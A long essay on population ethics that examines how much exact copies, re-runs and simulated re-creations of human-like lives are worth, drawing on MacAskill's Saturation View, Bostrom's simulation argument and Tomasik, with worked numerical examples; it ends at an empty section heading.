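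Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, consider the brief period after a physicist's measurement has branched the universe but before she knows the result. Each branch now contains a copy of her, and neither copy can tell which one she is. They argue that she should follow the Born rule rather than treat the branches as equally likely, though they find the latter tempting.

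The forum post about dominoes argues that people who ignore copies can't use this explanation. If the two physicists are in the same conscious state, and the number of copies of that state has no meaning, neither can sensibly wonder which copy she is. The post raises a similar problem for the physicist David Deutsch's derivation of the Born rule, which is based on how a rational person would bet. Suppose 12 computers are running the same experience, and we can reward either eight of them or six.

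According to the post, Deutsch's reasoning applies to these computers too. By symmetry, a game that gives a reward x to half the computers and y to the other half is worth the average of the two, and a similar argument extends this to three equal groups. If eight computers get x and four get y, we can split the eight into two groups of four and let one group win an extra z while the other loses z. This bet is fair, so it doesn't change the value of the game, but it leaves three equal groups with rewards of x + z, x − z and y, so the game is worth their average, ⅔x + ⅓y. If x is 1 and y is 0, rewarding eight computers is worth 0.67 and rewarding six is worth 0.5. People who ignore copies must think the two equally good, because both produce one kind of rewarded experience and one kind of unrewarded experience.

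If all this is right, evidence for the many-worlds interpretation would also be evidence that the number of copies matters. One could equally conclude that copies don't matter and the interpretation is false. The post's author takes both conclusions seriously, but also gives significant weight to a third possibility, that the interpretation is true, copies don't matter, and physicists still need a better derivation of the Born rule. In such a derivation, the physicist might look at an unfamiliar display before working out what it means. Her two copies would then have different experiences, so even someone who thinks identical copies don't matter could allow her to wonder which one she was. But the derivation also assumes that changes elsewhere don't affect her probabilities, which is harder to defend when those changes can create further versions of her with different experiences.

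Even if the interpretation is true, it gives only limited support to counting each copy equally. The physicist's odds of 2 to 1 come from the amplitudes, not the number of copies, since there need be only one of her on each branch. This may suggest that some experiences have more weight than others that feel just as real. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) lists amplitude among the things that might affect how much experience there is, along with the number of copies and how reliably a system computes.

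### When all the copies together have a fixed value

In *What if exact copies don't matter but future experiences still do?*, Timothy Chan tries to ignore the number of copies while still allowing our actions to matter in a universe that already contains every possible experience. He assumes that all exact copies of a given moment of experience have a fixed total value, however many there are. Our actions can still matter on this view because they change what the moment leads to, even though they can't change that value.

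Suppose 1,000 exact copies of a patient are waiting for an operation, and the anaesthetic will fail for 100 of them. Repairing the equipment so that it fails for only 10 raises the patient's chance of a painless operation from 90% to 99%. This counts as an improvement even if both outcomes already occur elsewhere. Duplicating the whole world would change nothing, because the proportions would stay the same.

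On Chan's view, an exact re-run of someone's life adds no value, because each moment leads to the same next moment as before. But a civilisation would have reason to re-run a life and continue it past the original death. Another good century could be very valuable, because it would improve the future of the moments that led up to it.

But Chan's view also seems to recommend making copies of terrible moments. Suppose a man is being tortured and cannot escape. If we made a billion copies of him as he is now and released each of them a second later, nearly all the moments just like his would lead to relief. On Chan's view that is a great improvement, whereas on Duplication we have added a billion seconds of torture. Proportions are also hard to define in an infinite universe, where infinitely many patients would have each outcome whether or not we repaired our equipment.

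Chan presents the idea as unfinished, and one version of the formula has an odd result. It values each moment at how good it is plus the expected value of what follows, then adds up these values for all the different moments. In a life of three moments worth a, b and c, the first gets a + b + c, the second b + c and the third c, for a total of a + 2b + 3c. Joy in the last moment therefore counts three times as much as equal joy in the first.

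### What a billion re-runs would be worth

Suppose a civilisation re-runs one good present-day life until it has been lived a billion times. The result might be worth a billion lives, one life, or anything in between. If the second run is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, all the runs together are worth about 21 lives.

The suffering in the life matters too. If the good in each run is worth 10 and the suffering −2, a single run is worth 8.

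| How repeats count | Value of a billion runs |
|---|---|
| Every run counts fully | 8 billion |
| Each run counts less, as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on | about 170 |
| Repeats count for nothing | 8 |
| Repeated good counts for nothing, but repeated suffering counts fully | about −2 billion |

The last row combines two beliefs that many people may find natural, that repeated suffering counts and that repeated good does not. The reasons for preferring a billion different people to a billion Alices concern variety, fairness and gratitude, and none of them makes a repeated pain hurt less. But anyone who holds both beliefs has to regard most re-runs of ordinary human lives as harmful, even though those lives are good on the whole. Discounting the net value of each repeated life would avoid this, but the same discount would then apply to a repeated life of nothing but misery.

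Unification doesn't allow this kind of asymmetry. If a second run produces no second experience, it produces no second pain either, and someone could run a million copies of a mind in agony without doing any further harm. Acting on that belief would be dangerous. Someone who thought there was only a 10% chance that each copy suffers separately should still expect a million copies of a year's agony to add about 100,000 years of agony. Caution about suffering is also easy, because it only requires us not to make the copies.

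Re-running happy lives uses resources that could support different lives. Suppose that running one more copy of Alice takes a third of the resources needed to run someone new. If there is a 50% chance that copies count fully, and otherwise they count for nothing, using the resources for copies produces 1.5 times as much expected value as using them for new people. If the chance is 30%, copies produce only 0.9 times as much, so new people are the better choice.

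Filling Bostrom's supercluster of 10³⁸ minds with exact re-runs of the 10¹⁰ people alive today would mean running each person 10²⁸ times at once. If every run counted fully, the supercluster would be worth 10³⁸ lives, and present-day human experience would account for all of that value. If repeats added no value, it would be worth no more than 10¹⁰ lives. Even if every run counted fully, the total view wouldn't favour re-running us, because it would be better to repeat whatever experience yields the most wellbeing per unit of energy.

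### Votes and shares for people who can copy themselves

Copies that live in the wider world don't stay identical for long. As soon as one hears a remark that another doesn't, they have different experiences, even on Unification. Each then has interests of its own, and society has to decide what each is entitled to.

Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively suggest that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence, and that two runs of one program produce twice as much experience as one. But they don't think equal moral status always calls for equal treatment. For instance, a doctor with only one dose of a drug may have reason to give it to the younger of two patients who matter equally, because the younger one has more to gain from it.

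Voting is one area where Bostrom and Shulman expect treatment to differ. A candidate who was going to lose an election by a million votes could make two million copies of himself. They think that once people can mass-produce minds that will reliably support a cause, a democracy must either give up "one person, one vote" in its present form or regulate who can create such minds. They suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies to reduce the incentive to make them.

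This would penalise the copies for something their maker did, as if a state denied the vote to people whose parents had broken the law by having them. Regulating the maker is fairer, but it doesn't help once the copies exist. Some copying could also harm the copies. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant worker might copy herself until there was an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented to their jobs.

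They also propose minimum shares of resources. They think everyone should have access to a fantastically good life and, somewhat less certainly, at least one quadrillionth of all the resources in the accessible universe. With 20 billion galaxies of 10¹¹ stars each, a quadrillionth is 2 million star systems, and the shares of 10 billion people add up to 0.001% of the total. They are even less certain that humanity as it now exists should control a significant fraction, such as 10%. They think it very plausible that past generations should get some consideration, perhaps more than 1% of humanity's allocation, since it might be possible to benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes or building replicas of them.

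Such guarantees would fail if every copy could claim a new share, because someone who made a quadrillion copies of herself could claim the entire universe. One solution is to give each person a single share to divide among any copies she makes. If a woman with 2 million star systems became 1,000 people, each would have 2,000. If one of them fell ill, her pain would matter as much as if she had never been copied, even if she had only a thousandth of the original share and a thousandth of a vote.

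## How much do similar lives add if variety matters?

Kent wanted a rule that would use the differences between lives to value any collection of them, and MacAskill has since proposed one. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft he wrote after working on the idea with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, presents a theory in which similar experiences add less and less value as they accumulate. Present-day human experience here means experience like ours, whoever has it. If MacAskill is right, the best future includes some experience of this kind, which other kinds can't replace, though it may be only a small part of that future.

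### Why most theories favour copies of one life

MacAskill compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ in almost every way, and some are slightly better off than others. In Homogeneity, there are just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Many people prefer Variety, but nearly every established theory of population ethics ranks Homogeneity higher because it has more total wellbeing, a higher average and no inequality.

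That ranking follows from two principles that most of these theories accept:

- Pareto. If two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better.
- Anonymity. If two worlds have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains a gardener, a surgeon and a composer, with wellbeing of 98, 99 and 100. If we raise the gardener and the surgeon to 100 without changing the kinds of lives they lead, Pareto implies that the world has improved. Anonymity implies that this improved world is exactly as good as one with three copies of the composer, since both contain three people at 100. The world with three composers is therefore better than Variety. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by applying both principles only to comparisons that hold the types of life fixed. On his theory, raising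 the gardener and the surgeon to 100 improves the world, but then replacing them with copies of the composer makes it worse, because two types of life disappear.

Digital minds could make this a practical problem, because a civilisation could run the most efficient design everywhere. If only levels of wellbeing matter, as some theories hold, the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to keep making replicas of one life, or of a few. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem.

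Some readers doubt that a monoculture would contain as much wellbeing as the example assumes. One comment on Forethought's newsletter points out that if everyone is a copy of the composer, her friendships are as unreal as those in Nozick's experience machine. Copying whole communities would solve this problem, but it would also weaken the case against copying. A reader of MacAskill's *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* thinks it isn't obvious that a universe full of copies of one improved Earth would be worse than a more varied one.

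### Four arguments for variety

Variety can be useful without being good in itself. It helps people learn, and a civilisation unsure what is valuable might create many kinds of life as a hedge. MacAskill accepts this but thinks, for four reasons, that variety is also good in itself.

MacAskill imagines a moment of love or insight far better than anything anyone has yet felt, but slightly less good than another moment that would take the same resources. A civilisation that maximised wellbeing would replay the better moment for as long as it could and never produce the other. MacAskill considers this a tremendous loss. In a comment on MacAskill's forum post *The Saturation View* (2026), a reader posting as JKM replaces the wonderful moments with tortures. JKM would rather repeat the milder of two tortures forever than alternate it with a slightly worse one, because JKM thinks all that matters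 is having less suffering. Anyone who values variety only among good things needs to explain why it doesn't also matter among bad ones.

MacAskill thinks most people who could live for an extraordinarily long time would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they could never get bored. Some philosophers, including R. M. Hare, think an impartial person should judge a world as if they had to live every life in it. Someone who did that would presumably also want the lives to differ. Paolo Lammens, another reader of the forum post, doubts that we can imagine being unable to get bored. If we can't, our preference for variety may reflect an ordinary dislike of repetition, which the figures for wellbeing already include.

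The forum post *Population ethics and the value of variety* tests whether variety matters by imagining people who forget an experience before having it again. Eating the same ice cream twice is plausibly twice as good as eating it once, but this is less clear for watching a great film. A musician who writes a song, forgets it and writes it again is in something like a horror story. These judgements suggest that variety matters more for creation and discovery than for simple pleasures. A civilisation might then lose little if people repeatedly taste the same ripe pear, but a great deal if every composer writes the same symphony.

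MacAskill's third argument is that many goods have special value the first time they occur, as Hurka thinks achievements do. Michelangelo's *David*, for example, is worth more than any replica, and perhaps experiences are similar. JKM replies that it doesn't matter whether a polar bear takes a route no bear has taken before, if no one's welfare is affected. The argument is also stronger for achievements than for happiness, because being first is part of what makes an achievement impressive.

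The last argument is that valuing variety helps with other problems in population ethics. Most importantly, it offers a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, as Kent also suggested, because lives barely worth living may be very similar. JKM notes that this is a reason to accept the whole theory rather than independent evidence that variety is valuable.

### Lighting up a map

MacAskill pictures all possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together and a light above each point. Each happy experience sends current to its own light and those nearby. Each extra unit of current brightens a light by less than the one before, and the brightness approaches a maximum but never reaches it. In this picture, the best future lights up as much of the wheel as possible.

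The formal theory has five parts:

- Types. The type of an experience includes its feel, complexity and content, but not how much wellbeing it contains.
- Distance and size. A metric measures how different any two types are, and a measure assigns a size to each region of the map.
- Intensity. I⁺(s) is the positive wellbeing at or near the point s, with closer experiences generally counting for more. I⁻(s) is the corresponding amount of negative wellbeing.
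- Illumination. A function f converts intensity into brightness. It starts at 0 and rises towards 1, more and more slowly.
- Caps. C(s) is how much value there is at the point s when it is fully lit.

The value of a world is its positive illumination minus its negative illumination, added up over the whole map:

V = ∫ C(s) f(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) f(I⁻(s)) ds.

The points could represent whole lives instead of experiences. MacAskill leans towards experiences, because a theory based on whole lives would imply that we should help people with very unusual lives before people with common ones, even if those with common lives were worse off and we could help them more.

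His toy model has nine cells in a three-by-three square, and a cell with I units of wellbeing has a brightness of f(I) = I/(I + 1). Lives that are barely good or barely bad light only the middle cell. Each of the other eight types spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, so a corner type reaches four cells and a side type reaches six. Suppose there are 8 units of wellbeing in one corner, 6 in the middle of an adjoining side, and 4 units of suffering in another corner. Four cells then get 2 + 1 = 3 units of wellbeing and a brightness of 0.75 each, and two more get 1 unit and a brightness of 0.5 each, for a total of 4. The suffering puts 1 unit in each of four cells, for a total of 2, so the world is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

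A single type of experience reaches at most six cells, so in this model a world with only one type is always worth less than 6, however many copies it contains, while a varied world can get arbitrarily close to 9. MacAskill thinks a realistic map would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and that each experience would reach only a tiny part of it.

### A worked example

We can calculate shares more easily with a simpler map. Suppose it has 100 regions of equal importance, each experience affects only its own region, and a region with I units of wellbeing has the value

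f(I) = I/(I + 10).

Twenty units of wellbeing are worth 20/30, or 0.67, in one region, but 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 if split evenly between two. The value of adding a little more wellbeing to a region is proportional to 10/(I + 10)², so it falls quickly as the region's total wellbeing, I, grows.

| Wellbeing already in the region | Value of the region | Value of a little more, compared with an empty region |
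|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1/4 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 1/100 |
| 990 | 0.99 | 1/10,000 |

If human-like experience fills one of the 100 regions, it can supply at most 1% of the attainable value. A future without it could still score 0.99, which is near-best. But once the other regions are almost full, no amount of extra happiness in them can make up for the missing 1%, whereas on the total view it could.

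Even very inefficient human-like lives can be worth creating. Suppose a unit of resources produces 1 unit of wellbeing in human-like minds and 1,000 units in the minds of every other region. The total view would devote no resources to human-like minds. On this map, a civilisation should start creating them once every other region has about 306 units of wellbeing. Those regions are then about 97% lit, so spending more resources on them adds less value than starting on the empty human-like region.

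Reaching that point takes about 30 units of resources. If the civilisation has 1,000 units, the best division gives human-like lives about 235 of them, nearly a quarter, even though these lives supply just under 1% of the value. Their share is so large because their region takes more resources to light than any other. Giving them only 0.01% of the resources, as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, would light about 1% of their region. A much richer civilisation, with a million units, could light 99% of the region using 990 of them, or about 0.1% of its resources.

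### What a future with only human-like lives would miss

A future that contains only human-like lives does much worse on the same calculation. In his responses, MacAskill considers a future of joyful and highly diverse lives that all originate in human life or take inspiration from it. Without alien or otherwise inhuman forms of life, this future could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. In the 100-region example, it would score at most 0.01, however many galaxies it filled. MacAskill takes this to support Yudkowsky's view that a near-best future is a very narrow target.

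Human-like experience would make up a larger share of the total value if its region had a higher cap. If it could contribute 99 units of value and each of the 99 other regions only 1, it would account for half of the total. The theory allows this, but someone would have to explain why the human region at its cap is worth 99 times as much as any other.

The share also depends on how much of the space of possible experiences human experience covers. Suppose experiences can differ in ten independent ways, such as how complex they are and how long each moment seems to last, and human experiences cover half of the possible range in each. They would then fill (1/2)¹⁰ of the space, or about 0.1%. They would fill 12.5% if there were only three such ways, and about 35% if there were ten but human experiences covered 90% of the range in each. Nobody has listed the ways that matter or measured the human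 range in each.

A free civilisation might also leave many kinds of experience unexplored. MacAskill imagines future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible and all choose the same few experiences. The result is a monoculture, even though each choice makes sense for the person making it. If these beings cared about variety, they might all prefer that different groups live in different ways. One group might agree to go on living roughly as we do now, even though its members could be happier living differently, and the rest would have a reason to compensate them.

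### Do past lives make re-runs less valuable?

PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have been born. If each additional similar life adds less value than the last, repeating one of those lives might seem to add very little.

MacAskill doesn't draw that conclusion. He thinks a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much value as the first, whether it is exact or differs only in the shade of some background object. On Unification, by contrast, an exact copy adds nothing and a slightly altered one counts in full. In the Forethought draft, he suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas (about 10³⁶) to get more than halfway to the limit on value for their type.

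Suppose the value of n similar lives rises toward a limit as n/(n + k), where k is the number of lives needed to reach half the limit. After n lives, the next is worth (k/(n + k))² times as much as the first. The table makes the harsh assumption that all 117 billion people count as a single type.

| Lives needed to reach half the limit | Value of the next human life, compared with the first |
|---|---|
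| 10⁹ | 0.00007 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.21 |
| 10¹³ | 0.98 |
| 10³⁶ | practically 1 |

On MacAskill's figure, the human lives already lived make no noticeable difference to the value of the next one. Including other animals wouldn't change this. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. Even if they all had lives just like ours, the next human life would lose only about a billionth of a billionth of its value.

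The number of future re-runs matters much more. A supercluster of 10³⁸ minds could run each of the 10¹⁰ people now alive 10²⁸ times. If each person is a separate type, every run counts almost fully, because 10²⁸ is far smaller than 10³⁶. If all human lives belong to one type, that type is 99% saturated, and the 10³⁸ lives together are worth about 10³⁶, or 1% of their value on the total view. MacAskill offers 10³⁶ as an example of how large the number could be, not as an estimate.

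Copies may also take fewer resources than new lives. If a copy of Alice takes a third of the resources needed for someone new, copying her is more efficient until there are about 0.7k of her. If k is 10³⁶, a civilisation that accepted the Saturation View would have no reason to run anyone else until there were about 7 × 10³⁵ copies of Alice.

### Who is better off in the varied world?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks Homogeneity is obviously better than Variety. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, he argues that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and no one's better. We can tell those who lose out that the universe is now more varied, but that benefits nobody in it. He cites Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that we should ask how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

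MacAskill replies that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the whole world, and that variety doesn't have to benefit anyone to be valuable. If every improvement had to be good for someone, art, knowledge and the natural environment couldn't have value apart from their effects on wellbeing either. He also returns to the comparison with a single life. A woman who chooses a wide range of wonderful experiences makes some moments of her life less happy than they could have been, but it would be odd to object on behalf of one of those moments.

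The reply about art and nature shows that Thornley's principle rules out a good deal, though people who think only wellbeing matters will accept that. MacAskill acknowledges that the comparison with a single life assumes that boundaries between people matter no more than boundaries between moments. The woman also benefits from the variety in her life, because she can remember last year's experiences and look forward to new ones, whereas the gardener in a varied world may never learn that the composer exists. A participant in the discussion of *The saturation view some responses* similarly argues that we judge a life as a whole far more than we judge a world as a whole. On a strict person-affecting view, variety that benefits no one can't make the world better.

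Another reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that, on this view, if nobody has ever eaten an M&M or anything like it, but many people have already enjoyed lives of perfect bliss, one person's first M&M could be worth more than giving perfect bliss to any number of others. This happens in the worked example, where adding a million units of wellbeing to a region that already has a million raises its value by about 0.000005, while adding a thousandth of a unit to an empty region raises its value by about 0.0001, or 20 times as much. MacAskill's best defence is that saturation would begin only at numbers so vast that our intuitions about them are unreliable. That also answers a reader who asked whether he counts for less because he has an identical twin, since any discount for only two people would be far too small to matter.

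### How distant lives affect the value of ours

On the Saturation View, the value of a new experience depends on how many similar ones occur elsewhere, so we can't compare two futures without knowing about those our choice doesn't affect. The total view doesn't require this knowledge. Tobias Häberli, commenting on the forum post, finds it very hard to accept that a deep and happy life could add almost nothing because strangers had lived similar ones. He also points out that we will probably never know whether distant aliens have experiences like ours, even though this could radically change how much our actions matter.

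MacAskill replies that only similar experiences affect each other's value. We can ignore aliens and ancient Egyptians if their experiences are unlike any that our choices affect. If perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, he thinks it would be natural to prefer creating something new. He compares the total view to Newtonian physics, which works well in ordinary conditions and fails only in extreme ones. Häberli answers that the objections to the total view also involve extreme numbers, so it is fair to judge the Saturation View by its implications in such cases.

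Distant lives could greatly affect the human share. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that the universe is at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if life arises in many places, at least 99% of it is probably beyond our influence. Suppose 99 other civilisations have experiences like ours, and each contributes 10 units to the same region. If we were alone, our 10 units would be worth 0.5. Added to the other civilisations' 990, they are worth about 0.0001, roughly 5,000 times less. In that case, someone who wanted to improve the universe as a whole would do better to create minds that the other civilisations lacked.

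If the universe is infinite and every kind of experience occurs infinitely often, then on the Saturation View each kind already contributes all the value it can, and nothing we do can add more. A reader of MacAskill's responses thinks this is a worse problem for the Saturation View than for the total view, whose defenders can at least say that a local change is good.

The Forethought draft anticipates the problem and grants that we may live in such a universe. It also describes an advantage the theory has in other infinite worlds. On the Saturation View, adding a few lives of new kinds to an infinite monoculture makes it better, even though total wellbeing is already infinite. For a map that is already full, MacAskill considers accepting that extra lives make no difference, but he leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small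 quantities. Each region then stays an infinitesimal distance from full brightness, so another happy life is still an infinitesimal improvement. We could then rank our options, but preserving human experience, like everything else humanity could do, would add only an infinitesimal amount of value.

### Varied suffering

MacAskill also imagines two hells. In Diverse Hell, an enormous number of people each suffer a different torture. Uniform Hell contains the same number of people, all exact copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. He is inclined to think Diverse Hell is worse, but is much less sure of this than of the value of varied happiness. In his responses, he says someone who disagrees could treat all suffering as one type while still distinguishing many types of happiness.

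If suffering saturates, further suffering eventually adds almost nothing to the badness of the world. In the worked example, 10 units of torment in an empty region subtract 0.5 from the world's value, but the same torment in a region that already has 990 units subtracts only 0.0001, so a small new pleasure elsewhere could outweigh it. MacAskill calls this the cheap suffering problem and thinks the strongest argument against his view is how it handles very bad worlds. One participant in the discussion of *The saturation view some responses* worries that the view makes suffering on factory farms count for less than people usually assume. That wouldn't follow at anything like MacAskill's figure of 10³⁶, because there are far too few farm animals.

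If the value of happiness has a limit but the badness of suffering doesn't, we would have to give up any amount of bliss for the slightest reduction in the chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome. MacAskill thinks that every way of handling suffering has some very implausible implication.

The choice matters for preserving human lives because they contain both joy and suffering. Suppose each life has 10 units of good experience and 2 of suffering, with all the good experiences in one region and all the suffering in another of equal importance. Without a limit, each unit of suffering subtracts 0.1, the same amount that each unit of the first small amount of happiness adds.

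| Number of similar lives | Value if suffering saturates too | Value if suffering has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.04 | −19 |

Each life contains five times as much good as bad, yet 100 of them together are worth little or are very bad, because the value of the joy reaches its limit first. As with other ceilings on value, counting each life as a whole would help, but it would again raise MacAskill's worry about favouring people with unusual lives.

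### Who draws the map?

MacAskill thinks that, at least for now, we can treat types, distances and caps as mathematical structures "that generate the axiology we want", and he doesn't claim to have discovered the map. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that a theorist who adjusts the map to fit their intuitions will get the results they hoped for. The essay argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by trying different ways of life, which John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". If so, no one could draw the map in advance, because the people who might discover new ways of living well don't exist yet.

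Whether valuing variety avoids the Repugnant Conclusion depends on how the map of experiences is drawn. MacAskill avoids it by assuming that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the map. Lammens calls this wishful thinking, since barely good lives might be more varied than excellent ones. MacAskill replies that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, don't come in barely good forms. But someone could have great insights and great misery that almost cancel out. A comment on *The Saturation View* adds that if a computer can be conscious, there may be no limit to how complex and distinctive such experiences could be, in which case enough of these lives would outweigh any number of excellent ones. MacAskill accepts a version of the Repugnant Conclusion involving such lives, which he doesn't find repugnant.

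A reader of Forethought's newsletter asks why value should have a ceiling at all, when a logarithm also gives less and less for each addition but never stops growing. The answer matters because human-like experience can be irreplaceable only if there is a ceiling. With diminishing returns alone, replacing it takes more wellbeing elsewhere but is still possible. Suppose that each of the 100 regions has I = 990 units of wellbeing and a value of ln(1 + I/10). Losing the human region would remove 4.6 of the total value of 460, but increasing the wellbeing in each of the other regions by about 5% would make up for it.

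How much similar lives add also depends on how finely we distinguish between types of experience. Another reader imagines a universe of copies of one extremely rich life, with friendship, scholarship, sport and art in it, and asks whether that universe would be missing much. It would lack the painter who lives like a monk and devotes everything to one kind of picture. Her life adds a type of experience if we distinguish finely, but the copies' own painting may already cover it if we distinguish coarsely. The same could be true of human experience: if a digital mind's joy in seeing an old friend is of the same type as ours, that type would still exist after the last human had gone.

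## Could most lives like ours be re-creations?

Human-like experience could also outlast humanity if a later civilisation re-created it, perhaps many times over. Present-day human experience here means lives of roughly the kind people have had up to now, whether originals or re-creations. If re-creations vastly outnumbered the originals, it might seem that they would make up much of the future's value.

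### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, describes what he calls ancestor-simulations, computer models detailed enough to reproduce the entire mental history of humankind. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. To estimate the computing needed, he multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. The result is roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations, ten times the figure he prints, though he says that an error of several orders of magnitude would matter little. Simulating the surroundings adds little computation, because the computer can leave out fine detail until someone looks. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could run all of human history in about 15 millionths of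 a second.

Suppose that a fraction s of civilisations at our level survive long enough to build such computers, that a fraction i of the survivors want to run ancestor-simulations, and that each of these runs n of them on average. For every original history there are then s × i × n simulated ones, so the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

sin ÷ (sin + 1).

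If a tenth of civilisations survive, one survivor in a thousand is interested, and each interested civilisation runs a billion simulations, there are 100,000 simulated histories for every original. Since n could be far larger than a billion, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

- Almost no civilisations at our level survive to reach this "posthuman" stage.
- Almost no posthuman civilisations run ancestor-simulations.
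- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument doesn't show which of these is true. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among them. Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that Bostrom has since defended a probability of around 20% that we live in a simulation.

If almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated, Bostrom thinks each of us should be almost certain of being simulated. He gives the example of a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it and you know nothing about your own genes, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. This reasoning works only if nothing in your experience suggests whether you are simulated.

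Bostrom also concludes that unless we already live in a simulation, our descendants will almost certainly never run ancestor-simulations. So someone who hopes for a future full of faithful re-creations of lives like ours has to take seriously that their own life may be one of them.

### A huge number and a tiny share

Suppose the future holds 10³⁰ lives, and one in a million of them re-creates a life from human history up to now. That would make 10²⁴ re-created lives against about 10¹¹ originals, or ten trillion re-creations for each person who has ever lived, so almost every life like ours would be a re-creation. Yet if value adds up across lives and all lives are equally good, re-creations would account for only a millionth of the future's value.

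The simulation argument depends on how many re-created lives there are compared with the originals, which are few. But the re-creations' share of the future's value depends on how they compare with everything else in the future. In this example, re-creations outnumber originals if they make up more than one in 10¹⁹ of the future's lives.

Let p be the proportion of future lives that are re-creations, and let e be the value of an average other life as a multiple of the value of an average re-creation. The re-creations' share of value is

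p ÷ (p + (1 − p)e).

| Proportion of future lives that are re-creations | Value of each other life, compared with a re-creation | Re-creations for each original | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 | 10¹³ | 0.0001% |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 10¹³ | 0.0000001% |
| Half | 1 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 50% |
| Half | 1,000 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | about 10¹⁹ | 50% |
| One in a million | One millionth | 10¹³ | 50% |

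The share is large only if re-creations make up a large proportion of all lives or the other lives are worth very little. The last row might describe a civilisation whose other minds were barely conscious, but that would probably not be a best feasible future. The table also assumes that every re-creation counts in full. If exact repeats add no value, a faithful re-run of history adds nothing, because the originals have already lived.

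*Innocence Lost* (Dainton 2002) gives an example that counts days instead of lives. People in the future might visit the past through controlled hallucinations so vivid that, for a day, they believe they are living in 2002. The six billion people alive in 2002 had about 2 × 10¹² days of experience that year. If ten billion people live in each of the next 10,000 generations and each makes one such visit, there will be 10¹⁴ re-created days, about fifty for every original day. But a visitor who lives for 80 years spends only about 0.003% of her life in the re-creation.

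### Good deeds that happen many times over

In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) asks how re-creations should affect decisions about whom to help. By "future fanaticism" he means the view that the far future matters so much that helping anyone alive today is negligible, except for its long-term effects. He is mainly concerned with reducing suffering, including that of wild animals.

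If a woman spares her neighbour a year of pain, and ten trillion re-creations each contain a copy of her who makes the same choice, then ten trillion more neighbours are spared. Tomasik counts anything whose decisions mirror yours as a copy of you, even if its surroundings differ. He expects most re-creations to stop soon after our era, because simulating a later civilisation with planet-sized computers would take a planet-sized computer. On that view, copies who help their neighbours succeed, but those who try to improve the far future usually achieve nothing because their simulation ends first.

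His comparison uses five quantities:

- E is the amount of sentience on Earth over the next century or two, measured in years of typical human experience.
- N is the amount that a civilisation at our stage will go on to create, on average.
- F is the fraction of N that goes into re-creating planets on the verge of settling space, including their animals.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future sentience than a unit of present sentience, because future experiences may be more intense and easier to control.
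- D is a discount for how hard it is to affect the far future reliably.

For each original planet, short-term help can reach the E units of sentience there and the NF units in re-creations. Work on the far future has an impact proportional to N × T × D. Dividing the second by the first gives the advantage of far-future work:

TD ÷ (E/N + F).

Tomasik sets T at 10⁴, since perhaps 0.01% of future sentience will be 100 million times as intense as ours. He sets D at 10⁻³, discounting by a factor of ten because we can't be sure whether our distant effects will be good or bad, and by another factor of 100 because later generations may undo our work. He sets F at 10⁻⁶ by supposing that 0.01% of all sentience goes into ancestor-simulations and that 1% of these cover our period. E/N may be below 10⁻³⁰, so it hardly affects the result.

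On these figures, far-future work is still ten million times as valuable as short-term help. If nobody ever re-created our era, far-future work would be at least 10³¹ times as valuable, so the re-creations reduce the ratio by a factor of at least 10²⁴. Tomasik admits that his inputs are guesses, and he favours a mix of short-term work, far-future work and further research.

Short-term help does more good only if F is greater than TD. On Tomasik's figures, TD is 10, and F can't exceed 1, so short-term help would do less good even if a civilisation did nothing except re-create our era. But if future sentience is no more intense or controllable than ours, T is 1 and TD is a thousandth. Short-term help then does more good if more than a thousandth of all future sentience re-creates our era.

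This formula compares how much good we can do, not how much value the future contains. If F is 10⁻⁶, the re-creations hold a millionth of the future's sentience, and an even smaller share of its value if the rest of that sentience is more intense. So the woman's kindness could matter enormously even if lives like hers make up almost none of the future's value.

### Objections to Tomasik's argument

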